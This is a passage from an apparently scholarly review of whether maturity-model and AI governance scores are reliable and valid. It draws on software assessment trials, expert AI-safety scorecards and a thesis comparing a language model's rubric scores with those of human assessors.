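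Bach and Curtis disagreed about a failed air traffic control project at IBM, which scored high on maturity according to a government auditor Bach had spoken to. Curtis blamed an unrealistic schedule, which by IBM's account had led the team to bypass many of the company's standard processes. Even if Curtis is right, the rating would have misled a buyer about that project, because IBM had good processes that the team wasn't using. Neither writer measured how often this happens.

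The risk is greater for AI rubrics like Bhaladhare's, in which interview statements alone can earn no more than level 1. Sawang and Sornlertlamvanich (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Maturity in Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises*, argue that AI maturity models assume formal governance, specialist staff and steady investment. Small firms often rely on the owner's personal supervision and on outside vendors. An owner who reads every AI-drafted letter before it goes out may oversee AI more closely than a bank with an approval policy, but would score no higher than level 1 if the only evidence were an interview. Their paper is conceptual, with no data on how often small firms lose marks in this way.

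Software research is mixed on whether scores mean the same thing at small and large firms. In the trials of ISO/IEC 15504, higher capability went with better project performance mainly in organisations with more than 50 IT staff. Three other analyses that El Emam and Goldenson review found that size made no difference, and an older study found that standardised processes went with success in small organisations but not in large ones. Until someone settles this, a regulator shouldn't assume that a score of 2 means the same risk at a start-up as at a bank.

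### How many maturity models anyone has tested

Design researchers have set out procedures for building maturity models, and they advise testing as part of the process. *A measurement framework to assess software maturity models* (Alshareef et al., 2025) summarises several of these procedures. De Bruin and colleagues (2005) give six phases: scope, design, populate, test, deploy and maintain. Becker and colleagues (2009) ask designers to compare a new model with existing ones, develop it in repeated rounds, evaluate it and document the work. They noted that the designers of even widely used models rarely explained their design in detail, which makes it hard for others to check. Mettler (2011) proposed a four-phase cycle to address weak theory.

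Few designers seem to have followed the advice on testing. Dos Santos-Neto and Costa reviewed 409 articles on maturity models published between 1973 and 2017 and found that 12 (3%) addressed validation, according to Alshareef et al. This is a count of articles, so it doesn't mean that 97% of models failed a test or never had one. A review of 34 information systems articles also found that most models were conceptual and validation was scarce. For AI, *Artificial intelligence maturity model* (Sadiq et al., 2021) reviewed 15 studies selected from 686 records and found that most concentrated on developing a model, with or without testing it.

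Calling a maturity model "validated" can also mean very little. To validate a model, de Bruin and colleagues recommend case studies, surveys, interviews and focus groups, which mainly show whether practitioners find it clear and usable. Alshareef et al. tested their own framework for judging maturity models through expert feedback and case studies, in which the models scored between 83.3% and 93.2% for quality. They did not check whether organisations rated higher by those models performed better.

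User satisfaction is weak evidence that maturity levels measure governance. In the trials of ISO/IEC 15504, 93% of the managers who sponsored an assessment agreed that it gave valuable direction on priorities. In a follow-up about a year after assessments in those trials, only 5 of 14 sponsors said that the assessment had been well worth the money and had a major positive effect. Sponsors could easily say that an AI governance rubric gave them valuable direction, yet not report a major benefit a year later.

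### Whether the scores hang together

The Capability Maturity Model and ISO/IEC 15504 have faced much harder tests than most. One is internal consistency, the extent to which the separate items on a scale rise and fall together across organisations. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which is a different statistic from Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = N / (N − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

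N is the number of items. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances and alpha is 0. El Emam and Goldenson give an example with five items whose variances add up to 15.81 and a total score whose variance is 53.95, so alpha is 1.25 × (1 − 0.293), or 0.88. They cite 0.9 as the minimum when important decisions depend on the scores.

Both scales reach or nearly reach that minimum. Fusaro, El Emam and Smith (1997) found an alpha of 0.94 or higher for both the Software Engineering Institute's 1987 questionnaire and the first version of what became ISO/IEC 15504. El Emam found 0.89 for levels 1 to 3 of the revised standard and 0.90 for levels 4 and 5.

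These figures are easy to overinterpret. Alpha rises with the number of items, so the 1987 questionnaire's 0.94 would drop to 0.84 if it had 26 questions instead of 85. The formula also assumes that all the items measure one quality. The studies of dimensions contradict this, so El Emam calculated a separate alpha for each dimension. Alpha can also be high because an assessor who is impressed by an organisation's well-written policies scores every item a little higher, which makes the items rise and fall together. A language model that responds to polished prose could raise alpha in the same way.

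### Whether higher levels go with better results

Predictive validity, the extent to which scores correlate with later or independent results, is the test that matters most to a regulator. El Emam and Goldenson reviewed the studies available in 1999. Although Goldenson worked at the Software Engineering Institute, which owned the Capability Maturity Model, they reported weak results as well as strong ones.

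| Data | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 138 people at 56 organisations | Higher levels went with better schedules, quality, productivity, customer satisfaction and morale, but not significantly with meeting budgets | Respondents judged their own organisations |
| 15 projects at one organisation | Every result pointed in the expected direction, but the evidence wasn't strong | Few projects, one organisation |
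| Software products at one organisation | Fewer defects at higher capability, after adjusting for size and staff ability; gains shrank as capability rose | One organisation |
| Clients of a consultancy with its own seven-level scale | From lowest to highest level: productivity up 350%, defects down 90%, schedules down 70% | Teams reconstructed some of the data from memory |
| Projects in the ISO/IEC 15504 trials | Better performance with higher capability in some processes, mainly software design | Weak evidence for small organisations |

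The best outcome data come from US Air Force contracts, because the contractors had to report costs and schedules in the same format. El Emam and Goldenson reanalysed 25 software projects from these records. Their cost index divides the budgeted cost of the finished work by its actual cost, so 1 means on budget. Their project-level figures give a median distance from 1 of 0.76 at level 1, 0.22 at level 2 and 0.05 at level 3. A trend this strong would be very unlikely if level made no difference (p = 0.0001). For schedules the medians are 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, a much weaker trend (p = 0.098) that comes almost entirely from the level 1 projects.

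Those figures are impressive, but there were only three projects at level 1, and a project could count more than once if auditors or assessors had rated it twice. Projects at higher levels came in closer to budget, but when El Emam and Goldenson tested whether they also cost less, the trend was not significant (p = 0.17). They also excluded every rating from a government capability evaluation because, as Paulk and colleagues had warned, its result can differ from that of a voluntary assessment. A regulator's scoring would be much closer to a government evaluation than to a voluntary assessment.

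None of the studies shows that raising an organisation's level causes better results. Skilled engineers or a generous budget could produce both a high score and a good project. Published case studies exaggerate the benefits, since companies rarely publicise failed improvement programmes. Studies that rely on hard data may understate them, because organisations at low levels seldom keep records of defects or effort and so drop out of the sample. Overall, there is a real association, of uncertain size, between software maturity and some project results. The evidence is better than Bach allowed in 1994, but the objection Bach made in a 1999 postscript, that the studies don't compare the model with alternatives, still applies.

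### What is known about AI governance scores

The software findings may not apply to AI governance. A planning process directly controls whether a project meets its budget, whereas harm from an AI system also depends on what the system does, who uses it and how much authority it has. None of the recent work on AI rubrics shows that a higher governance score predicts fewer incidents or less harm. Acharya's evidence comes from a simulation, Bhaladhare uses invented organisations, Sawang and Sornlertlamvanich present no data, and Bosch and colleagues leave their hypothesis for later studies to test.

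A good study would score organisations first, count incidents afterwards, and adjust for size, sector and how heavily each one uses AI. It would need a large sample because serious incidents are rare. If 5% of low-scoring organisations and 2.5% of high-scoring ones had a serious incident each year, researchers would need about 900 organisations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. They would also need to find incidents without relying on the organisations' own reports. An organisation at level 4 monitors its systems and keeps logs, so it may report more incidents than one at level 1 that does not monitor its systems.

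Even perfect agreement between a language model and an assessor therefore shows only that they apply the rubric alike. A rubric might give a 1 to the owner who checks every letter and a 3 to a company whose approval policy nobody follows. If a model and an assessor both apply it faithfully, their kappa will be 1, and both will rank the worse-governed company higher. If the assessor's scores have a correlation of 0.2 with later incidents, the model's will too.

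Efforts to raise agreement could make a rubric less valid. Two raters will agree more easily on whether a signed policy exists than on whether staff exercise real judgement when they approve something. A designer who drops or rewrites every control that raters disagree on may end up with a checklist of documents. Language models would probably do well on that checklist, because they work from documents.

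Regulators can test part of this without waiting for a study of incidents. For the human oversight control, an examiner could submit 50 high-stakes test requests to the organisation's system and count how many go through without a person's approval. Repeating this at organisations with different scores would show whether the levels track what happens in practice. If a model and an assessor both gave an organisation a 4 and half of the requests went through unapproved, the fault would lie in the rubric or the evidence pack, and improving the model's agreement with assessors would not fix it.

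## Field studies of human assessors

How closely a language model can be expected to match an assessor depends on how closely trained people agree with one another. According to El Emam in 1998, the most extensive research on this agreement came from the SPICE trials. SPICE (Software Process Improvement and Capability dEtermination) was the international project that drafted ISO/IEC 15504, and in the 1990s its members tested the drafts by assessing working companies. The trials covered software development, but the assessors' task was close to scoring a governance rubric, since they interviewed staff, read documents and rated each practice on a short ordered scale.

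### How the trials measured agreement

A SPICE assessor rated one process at a time, such as configuration management on a particular project. The first version of the standard listed practices that make a process more capable, for example recording data on how it performs. The assessor gave each practice one of four ratings:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Not adequate | The practice is missing, or does nothing to satisfy its purpose |
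| Partially adequate | The practice does little to satisfy its purpose |
| Largely adequate | The practice largely satisfies its purpose |
| Fully adequate | The practice fully satisfies its purpose |

In these trials, the assessor rates how well the organisation carries out each practice, rather than choosing a maturity level. Each practice already belongs to a capability level from 1 to 5. With a rubric like Bhaladhare's, the assessor picks the level directly, so the trials' kappas are only a rough guide to how closely assessors would agree when using one.

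To measure agreement, the organisers split the assessment team into two groups, often of one person each. Both groups attended the same interviews and inspected the same documents. If there wasn't enough evidence, the team gathered more and both groups looked at it. Each group then rated the process on its own before they met to settle on a final rating. Many assessment methods have the team discuss strengths and weaknesses at the end of each day, but the trials barred discussion of a rating until both groups had made theirs, because it would have made the ratings dependent on one another.

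The researchers tested individuals because small teams were common. Of 35 assessments in the first phase of the trials, single assessors carried out three and pairs carried out 14.

### Fifteen processes at an aircraft company

*Assessor Agreement in Rating SPICE Processes*, by El Emam, Briand and Smith, reports a 1996 assessment at a UK aircraft manufacturer with 5,000 employees. The assessed projects produced software for test rigs, which engineers use to check an aircraft's electronics before fitting them. One external and one internal assessor rated each of 15 processes. The three external assessors received their processes at random. The five internal assessors had taken a five-day course the week before, and none assessed a project they worked on.

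The two assessors agreed on every rating for four processes: system requirements, joint audits and reviews, quality management, and managing resources and schedule. The other 11 varied widely:

| Process | Ratings | Exact agreement | Kappa, four points | Kappa, two points | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration management | 18 | 93% | 0.92 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Software requirements | 21 | 95% | 0.87 | 1.00 | Yes |
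| Project planning | 17 | 88% | 0.79 | 0.64 | Yes |
| Software design | 21 | 90% | 0.70 | 0.64 | Yes |
| System testing | 21 | 75% | 0.62 | 0.74 | Yes |
| Software testing | 18 | 94% | 0.65 | 1.00 | No |
| Peer review | 51 | 74% | 0.50 | 0.48 | No |
| Process definition | 18 | 50% | 0.37 | 0.52 | No |
| Writing the software | 19 | 57% | 0.33 | 0.68 | No |
| Quality assurance | 54 | 52% | 0.28 | 0.19 | No |
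| Maintenance | 13 | 16% | −0.13 | 0.20 | No |

The researchers set the pass mark at a kappa of 0.4, which they took as a sign that assessors had worked with reasonable rigour. A process passed if its kappa was significantly above 0.4 in a one-sided test at the 10% level. Nine processes passed and six failed.

Only four processes had a kappa below 0.4, and the other two of the six failures had kappas above it. In software testing, the assessors differed on only one of 18 ratings, but nearly all the ratings fell in one cell of the table, so the data couldn't rule out a lower kappa.

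The type of process did not predict how well assessors agreed. Agreement was perfect for joint audits and quality management, which are close to the subject of a governance rubric, but among the lowest for quality assurance and process definition.

### Internal and external assessors

El Emam and colleagues then checked whether one assessor had consistently rated the failed processes higher than the other had. For peer review and writing the software, each assessor gave the higher rating about equally often. The researchers could not say whether the disagreements came from unclear definitions, the four-point scale or too little evidence.

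Three processes failed because of severity bias. In maintenance, the internal assessor, a senior manager and the company's chief systems designer, gave much lower ratings than the external assessor. In quality assurance and process definition, the same external assessor gave lower ratings than the internal ones. The stricter assessors were only two people, one internal and one external, so these cases don't show that outsiders are stricter than insiders.

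In the quality assurance case, the internal assessor defended the higher rating with inside information, some of which the interviewees had not mentioned. El Emam and colleagues treat this as bias towards the organisation. But if the information was true, the higher rating may have described the company more accurately, even if the lower one fit the evidence better. Like the external assessor, a language model that scores an evidence pack has no inside knowledge to add.

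Experts in other fields also differ in how strictly they score, and the differences are consistent. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), mental health experts rated AI responses on a five-point scale. One expert scored higher than another in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. On whether a response kept proper boundaries, the strict expert gave a 2 in 163 of the 170 cases where the lenient expert gave a 4. Averaging those two scores would give a 3, which matches neither expert's judgement.

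The aircraft study is limited to one company and eight assessors. The researchers found no change in agreement from tiredness or growing familiarity as the assessment went on, but one of their tests had less than a 30% chance of detecting an effect of the size in their data.

### Fewer points on the scale

El Emam and colleagues suspected that assessors were confusing neighbouring points on the scale, so they merged points and recalculated kappa. One version combined "partially" and "largely". The other had only two points, "fully" or "largely" and "partially" or "not". Agreement rose on eight of the 11 processes that had any disagreement. For writing the software, kappa rose from 0.33 on four points to 0.45 on three and 0.68 on two. In quality assurance, where one assessor was stricter, it fell from 0.28 to 0.19.

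Luck would produce some of this improvement, because most processes had only 13 to 21 ratings and the researchers compared two mergers after seeing the data. Merging also discards information that a scoring rule may need. In the next draft of the standard, for example, a process reached level 2 only if its basic performance was "fully" achieved, but the two-point scale has no separate "fully" rating.

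### A benchmark from 70 process ratings

El Emam pooled four studies of this design, covering 19 projects at seven European organisations, to find out what kappa assessors usually reach. Across the 70 processes with a usable kappa, the lower quartile was 0.44, the median 0.62 and the upper quartile 0.78. El Emam called a kappa below 0.45 "poor" and advised anyone who gets one to consider changing the assessment method.

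The benchmark compares assessments with one another, so it doesn't show that 0.62 is good enough to award a contract or license an AI system. El Emam considered a benchmark tied to such decisions but found no clear basis for setting its threshold. He left the effect of unreliable scores on decisions to later research.

El Emam excluded one process from the aircraft study because an assessor's bias was extreme, so the benchmark shows slightly better agreement than the field results. All the kappas compare individuals, and El Emam assumed that teams of two or three would agree more closely. The kappas are also unweighted, and El Emam warned against interpreting weighted kappas on the same scale until researchers had settled on suitable weights.

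Kappa also varied considerably between processes rated by the same assessors with the same method. Some processes are harder to rate than others, and earlier work in the trials found that more capable processes tended to get more consistent ratings. Kappa from one assessment is therefore a poor guide to kappa in the next, whether the raters are people or models.

### The second phase at Sanofi

Simon, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *The Reliability of ISO/IEC PDTR 15504 Assessments*, tested the next draft of the standard at the drug company Sanofi in France. Assessors now rated broad attributes of each process, such as how well staff plan and track the work, instead of a long list of practices. Levels 1 to 3 had five attributes, each rated on a similar four-point scale. The same two assessors rated 40 instances of 12 processes in two parts of the company.

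Agreement was good throughout. Weighted kappa was 0.60 for the control of work products, 0.64 for both planning and process definition, 0.78 for basic performance and 0.86 for staff and resources. It was 0.70 for the capability levels derived from these ratings. Merging points on the scale improved agreement only for the control of work products, where kappa rose from 0.60 to 0.64. On the two-point scale, ratings of that attribute barely varied and kappa was 0.

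The conditions favoured agreement. Both assessors were external, so there was no gap between internal and external raters. They had worked together before and had completed nine SPICE assessments between them. Where the standard was vague, they added detail. For delivering and installing software, for example, they wrote seven extra practices, such as checking the delivery before installation. The results show what a well-matched pair can achieve with a more detailed rubric, and Simon and colleagues cautioned that another pair might do worse.

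The assessors also adjusted their ratings to the organisation's circumstances. In Simon and colleagues' example of customer support, a company with 2,000 users around the world needs dedicated staff, formal procedures and a service agreement, while a department with 20 users in one building can have its project leader log requests and meet the users regularly. The same informal practice could earn a good rating in the department and a poor one in the company. Two assessors who share an understanding of what suits a small department will agree on such cases, but a newcomer or a model won't find that understanding in the rubric.

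A study that the Sanofi researchers cite found substantial differences between an assessor who had carried out at least one assessment and one who had only taken the training, but no substantial differences among people who had carried out one or more.

### What disagreement costs

Assessors who disagree have to spend time agreeing on a final rating, which lengthens an already slow process. In feedback on one method based on the Capability Maturity Model, more than a third of team leaders and 38% of team members expressed concern about the time it took.

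El Emam, Simon and colleagues (1998), in *Cost Implications of Interrater Agreement for Software Process Assessments*, used the Sanofi assessments to estimate how much time disagreement between assessors adds. The two assessors logged the person-minutes they spent comparing notes and settling each process. The researchers related this time to the share of the five attributes on which the assessors had agreed beforehand, which averaged 71%.

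The effect of agreement on assessors' effort depended on the kind of process. At average agreement, assessors took about 70 person-minutes to settle processes that span the whole organisation, such as defining procedures or training staff, and about 38 to settle processes specific to one project. For the organisation-wide processes, each further attribute on which the assessors agreed saved about 25 person-minutes. The fitted line falls from about 109 person-minutes when they agreed on two of the five attributes to about 34 when they agreed on all five. For project processes, agreement made no detectable difference.

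Only ten of the 40 process instances were organisation-wide, and all the figures come from one pair of assessors, so the exact saving is uncertain. Many AI governance controls, such as a policy on who approves high-stakes decisions, also apply across an organisation. If they behave like the organisation-wide processes at Sanofi, a model that often disagrees with the assessor could add to the cost of an assessment.

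The assessors spent slightly more time collecting evidence on the processes where they agreed less (the correlation between time and agreement was −0.29). The researchers attribute this to assessors collecting more evidence when they are unsure of a rating and remaining unsure afterwards.

### Shared evidence and whole assessments

All these kappas measure agreement between two assessors who heard the same answers and read the same files. The researchers call this interrater agreement and distinguish it from "interassessment" agreement, which would compare two complete assessments of one organisation. In the trials, each assessor heard the replies to questions that only the other had thought to ask.

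They chose this design for practical reasons. If two assessors interview the same person separately, the interviewee may learn from the first interview which answers are well received, or may volunteer to the second assessor what the first had to ask for. Repeating every interview would also add substantially to the cost.

Two firms working separately might sample different projects, as Paulk and colleagues warned, and would ask different questions. Their ratings would probably differ more than those in the trials, but the trials can't show by how much. The researchers also did not test the reliability of the final ratings that assessors agreed on. El Emam and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume these were more reliable than individual ratings, but checking would have required a second team to reach its own consensus on the same process.

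A model that scores a finished evidence pack is in a similar position to the second assessor in the trials, so its agreement with an assessor can fairly be compared with the trials' kappas. Neither figure measures the effect of choices made by the person who compiled the pack. If an assessor interviews staff and a model scores the notes, the two may agree closely because the assessor's questions determined what evidence was collected.

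### Two assessors scoring AI controls

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) describes a tool that converts scores for security and governance controls into estimates of how feasible various attacks are. People score each control from 0 to 3. To check the human scoring, two assessors independently scored 15 controls, including incident response, rollback and the audit trail, for each of two open-source AI projects, KServe and vLLM.

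To narrow the task, the researchers fixed the version of each project, listed the files that could count as evidence for each control, and required a score of 0 if the evidence was missing. The assessors still gave the same score on only 18 of 30 controls (60%), though they were within one level on 29 (97%).

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 60% |
| Agreement within one level | 97% |
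| Kappa, unweighted | 0.41 |
| Kappa, linear weights | 0.58 |
| Kappa, quadratic weights | 0.73 |

Huang and colleagues describe this as moderate to substantial agreement, which fits the weighted figures. The unweighted kappa of 0.41 is in the bottom quarter of the SPICE benchmark, which also uses unweighted kappa. With only 30 scores, the 95% interval for the unweighted kappa is roughly 0.15 to 0.67, even if the scores are treated as independent.

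The researchers published both assessors' scores. One assessor averaged 0.93 and the other 1.03, so the disagreement did not come from one being harsher overall. They agreed on 11 of 15 controls for vLLM but only 7 of 15 for KServe. In half of the 18 matches, both assessors gave a 0. On the 21 controls for which at least one of them found some evidence, they gave the same score only nine times.

Seven of the 12 disagreements were about whether a control existed at all, with one assessor giving a 0 and the other a 1 or 2. The widest gap was on KServe's vulnerability scanning, which one assessor scored 0 and the other 2. Huang and colleagues found that disagreements clustered where documents described a practice but no dedicated file proved it. For example, documentation may mention security scanning without any sign that an automated check blocks unsafe code. The two assessors also differed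 on incident response for both projects.

Huang and colleagues argue that these differences are unlikely to dominate the tool's results because nearly all are within one level. This underestimates how much a one-level difference can matter. The tool gives an attack the highest feasibility rating if any core defence against it scores 0, so the difference between 0 and 1 can matter more than any other on the scale.

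The assessors settled their differences by inspecting the evidence again, and kept the lower score when the evidence remained ambiguous. This makes the final scores easier to defend in an audit, but it also biases them downward. A model trained or tested on such scores would look too generous if it interpreted ambiguous evidence in an organisation's favour.

Experts can agree much more closely when the material is self-contained. In *FUSE* (2026), three specialists in chemical and biological safety scored 50 AI outputs on defence and 50 on harm, without knowing which model had produced them. The intraclass correlation for absolute agreement was 0.91 for defence and 0.85 for harm, even though one specialist was consistently stricter and never used the top of the scale on the harm items. The specialists' kappas on the final verdicts were 0.71 and 0.68. Unlike these specialists, governance assessors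 also have to decide what a missing document means.

### Expert scorecards of AI companies

Experts also grade AI companies' safety practices in public scorecards. These resemble maturity assessments because graders judge documents against criteria and place each company on an ordered scale. Most are published without figures on how closely the graders agreed.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga and colleagues, 2024), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposes a way to grade safety frameworks, which are companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks from their AI. Graders score a framework from A to F on each of seven criteria: credibility, robustness, feasibility, compliance, empowerment, transparency and external scrutiny. The paper illustrates the rubric with hypothetical frameworks rather than real ones, so it has no figures on agreement between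 graders.

Alaga and colleagues expected graders to differ, because criteria such as robustness are hard to measure and the middle grades are hard to tell apart. They suggested surveying more than 20 experts if possible, and documenting the variance of the grades alongside the average. They also described a Delphi study, in which experts grade alone, discuss their reasons in a workshop and may then change their grades. This resembles the SPICE procedure, and as in any meeting of experts, participants may move towards the view of the most prominent person instead of the best argument.

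SaferAI, a non-profit, has produced a much more detailed scorecard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, using seven possible values from 0% to 100%. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the four sections, and a second did it for risk governance. Two others then reviewed every score, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable evaluators might disagree about the boundary between scores such as 25% and 50%, but their description of the method and its limits doesn't include how often the reviewers disagreed. The reviewers also started from someone else's score, which tends to pull later judgements towards it. The process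 may well have improved the scores, but it can't show how closely independent graders would have agreed.

Stelling and colleagues publish their reasons and supporting quotations for all 780 scores, so an outsider can repeat the scoring and calculate agreement. They disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%, so an outsider's scores would be especially useful for that company.

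Small differences in judgement could also change the companies' ranking. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The average criterion counts for about 1.5% of the total, so raising three such criteria from 25% to 50% would add just over one percentage point.

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven independent experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. Each expert graded only the areas that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the area grades. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0, and Mistral scored lowest, with 0.33.

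The panel's individual grades are confidential, and the index's account of its methods, limitations and results includes no measure of spread or agreement. A reader can't tell whether nearly all the experts gave Anthropic a C+ or whether some gave it a B and others a D. This matters most for close results, such as Z.ai's 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud's 0.87. If four experts graded an area and one of them had graded Alibaba Cloud a full letter grade higher there, its overall score would rise by about 0.04, enough to put it ahead of Z.ai.

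Comparisons between areas and between years are also uncertain. Existential safety got the lowest grades across the industry. The experts' written comments give substantive reasons for this, but the area might also have had stricter graders. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but the panel also gained a member and the index gained two indicators. The Future of Life Institute itself notes a tension between letting experts use their discretion and keeping grades consistent.

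Comparing scorecards is a poor substitute for measuring how well the assessors behind each one agree. Five companies appear both in SaferAI's scoring and in the index's grades for safety frameworks. The two rankings differ only in the order of Meta and Google DeepMind, which gives a rank correlation of 0.9. But the index took its indicators for that area from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence, so its panel was partly judging the same material. Companies also revised some of their frameworks between the two assessments. The Future of Life Institute could settle much of the question of how well its experts agree by publishing the highest and lowest grade each company received in each area, without naming who gave them.

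## Models and human experts scoring the same documents

In the SPICE trials, two assessors scored the same evidence without knowing each other's ratings. Researchers can test a language model the same way, by giving it the same evidence as a human assessor, but few have done so with governance documents. Bhaladhare compared one model with two people on a maturity rubric. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) compared ten models with six legal experts on compliance with the EU's AI Act.

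### Ninety scores at three invented organisations

Bhaladhare wrote evidence packs for three fictional organisations and decided in advance how mature each should be. Nexora, with about 4,200 employees, runs a public chatbot for personnel questions and has no evidence for seven of the 30 controls. Vertex Global, with about 12,000, runs an internal helpdesk assistant. It has a document for every control, but each has one gap, so most controls should score 2 or 3. Meridian Capital Bank, whose scores appeared in earlier sections, has board-approved policies, attack tests by an outside firm and monitoring figures, and should score 4 or 5.

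An operator worked through the controls one at a time, typing a short answer and uploading files, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each one. Two people scored the same 90 controls: a fellow graduate who had done security audits in academic research, and a compliance auditor from industry. Neither saw the model's scores or each other's before finishing. Both knew Bhaladhare personally, which the thesis lists as a limitation.

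| Organisation | Designed maturity | Model's average | Assessors' averages | Score the tool reported | Model's average as a percentage of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nexora | Low and uneven | 0.80 | 0.97 and 1.00 | 23% | 16% |
| Vertex Global | Moderate | 2.20 | 2.13 and 2.20 | 33% | 44% |
| Meridian Capital Bank | High | 4.03 | 3.87 and 3.93 | 71% | 81% |

The model's averages are close to the assessors', partly because its errors cancel out. On eight of the 30 controls at Vertex, the two assessors agreed with each other but not with the model, which scored three lower than they did and five higher. All eight disagreements were between scores of 2 and 3, the step from a partial effort to a formal procedure that staff follow. Bhaladhare calls this the most consequential threshold in the rubric.

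The model did well on a harder distinction at Vertex, where the operator submitted one document for two controls, one on the system's intended scope and one on the likelihood and impact of its risks. The model gave the scope control a 3 and the risk control a 4, because the document included figures for the risks. Both assessors gave the same scores as the model, although Bhaladhare had expected a 3 for the risk control.

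### Where the model and the assessors parted

The model and the assessors differed most on practices that the operator described but did not document. For Nexora's controls on privacy and adversarial testing, the operator typed a claim but uploaded no documents. The model gave each control a 1, and both assessors gave each a 3. A claim without documents earns a 1 under the rubric, so only the model followed it.

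Bhaladhare concludes that experienced assessors give credit for specific, plausible descriptions, and proposes adding examples to the prompt so that the model does the same. This would probably raise agreement between the model and the assessors, but it would also let organisations inflate their scores by giving a detailed description where the rubric requires documents.

The assessors may also have had better evidence. Bhaladhare gave them the whole evidence pack, while the model had only what the operator uploaded. Across the three organisations, the operator failed to upload existing evidence for seven controls. One was the bank's control on keeping the system's hidden instructions confidential, which the model scored 1 and both assessors scored 3. Bhaladhare attributes this gap to the assessors again being generous towards verbal claims, but the thesis's score log records that the pack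 contained evidence for this control, so they may have scored it higher because they had read that evidence.

Another passage suggests that the assessors did not use the whole pack. On Nexora's supply chain controls, Bhaladhare expected an average of 3 to 4, but the model averaged 2.0 at most and the assessors 1.5. The thesis's explanation, that the operator did not upload some files, could account for the model's scores but not for those of assessors who had every file. Without knowing which files the assessors used, nobody can tell how much of the gap on verbal claims comes from judgement.

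The model was sometimes more lenient than the assessors and sometimes stricter when the evidence was of the wrong type. Bhaladhare deliberately submitted an unsuitable document for Vertex's privacy control. The model found some relevant material in it and gave a 3, while both assessors gave a 2. At the bank, the operator uploaded a monitoring file for a control that requires a register of the tools the AI can use, and the model gave a 1. The bank also described its outside suppliers' components in text instead of a diagram. The model and the graduate gave that control a 3, but the industry auditor gave it a 5.

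The model also rarely gave a 5. In Bhaladhare's comparison it gave 29 of the bank's controls a 4 and one a 5, while the industry auditor gave two 5s and the graduate six. Level 5 requires trends over several periods, and Bhaladhare designed the packs as snapshots of a single month, so on a strict reading the model was right to give so few 5s. But the snapshots did include some trends. According to the log, the control on accuracy testing had a six-month trend and automated tests, and the model still gave it a 4 because the bank had no comparison with an outside benchmark.

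The prompt may have contributed to this. It asks the model to name one gap or missing item for every control, and has no option for evidence without gaps. This requirement may make the model less likely to award the top score. Bhaladhare did not test this, and the model named a gap even for the one control it scored 5.

### Why 81.1% doesn't beat 72.2%

The two assessors gave the same score on 65 of the 90 controls (72.2%). The model scored within half a level of the assessors' average on 73 (81.1%). Bhaladhare says the model's result "compares favorably" with the human figure, but the human figure counts only identical scores.

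When the assessors differ by one level, such as a 2 and a 3, their average is 2.5, and the model counts as matching if it gives either score. The assessors differed by one level on 23 of the 25 controls where they disagreed. By the same measure, each assessor would match the consensus on 88 of 90 controls, or 98%. That comparison favours the assessors, because each one's score makes up half of the average, but it shows how much easier the measure is to meet.

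The thesis gives enough detail for a fairer estimate. The two assessors agreed on 65 of the 90 controls. The thesis identifies 15 of those 65 where the model gave a different score, so the model matched both assessors on at most 50. On the other 25 controls, it could match only one of them. Its exact agreement with an individual assessor therefore averages at most 62.5 of 90 controls, or 69%, slightly below the assessors' 72% agreement with each other.

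The human figure is also hard to interpret. Both assessors had an overview file with the score range that Bhaladhare expected for each control, which probably made them agree more often. The model may also have had these ranges while it was scoring. The inventory of evidence files lists the overview as submitted for all controls, but the inventory is incomplete, so it's uncertain whether the operator uploaded it.

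### The scores behind the headline

Some of the thesis's averages and percentages don't match. Vertex's average of 2.20 out of 5 is 44%, but the tool reported 33%, which would need an average of about 1.65. Weighting can't explain the difference, because the overall score is the unweighted sum of the control scores divided by five times the number of active controls. The tool gives each control a high, medium or low priority, which sets the order of the questions and appears in the scoring prompt but isn't used to calculate the overall score.

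The thesis has two sets of model scores for the other two organisations. Nexora's 23% and the bank's 71% match the domain averages in their own chapters, which come to 1.13 and 3.57 overall. The averages of 0.80 and 4.03 match a later table comparing all three organisations. Vertex's 33% matches neither set. The order of the organisations is the same in every version, so the tool distinguished weak, moderate and strong evidence, but this was an easy test because Bhaladhare designed the three cases to be far apart.

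The difference between the two sets of scores matters more for the agreement figures. The bank's score log has 24 controls scored 4 and four scored 1, but the comparison with the assessors uses 29 scored 4 and one scored 5. Bhaladhare doesn't explain where the extra 4s came from.

The reported 81.1% can't come from the log. Bhaladhare says that the model scored nine controls lower than the assessors' consensus and eight higher, and so had no overall bias. In the log, the model scored at least 12 controls lower. Nexora and Vertex account for six of these. At the bank, neither assessor scored any control below 3, so the four controls that the model scored 1 there were also lower. The model also scored lower than the consensus on supplier components and continuous monitoring, which both assessors scored 5.

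If the bank's logged scores replace the comparison set, the match rate falls from 81.1% to about 78%, and the model scores 14 controls lower than the bank did and six higher. Most of the added low scores reflect missing or unsuitable files, which a tool that scores evidence should mark down. But the claim that the model had no overall bias depends on scores that are not in the log.

Bhaladhare reports no kappa. At the bank, the published counts put a limit on it, because the assessors' scores varied and the model's hardly did:

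| Scores at the bank | 3 | 4 | 5 | Highest possible kappa with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, in the comparison | 0 | 29 | 1 | |
| Industry auditor | 6 | 22 | 2 | 0.19 |
| Graduate | 8 | 16 | 6 | 0.09 |

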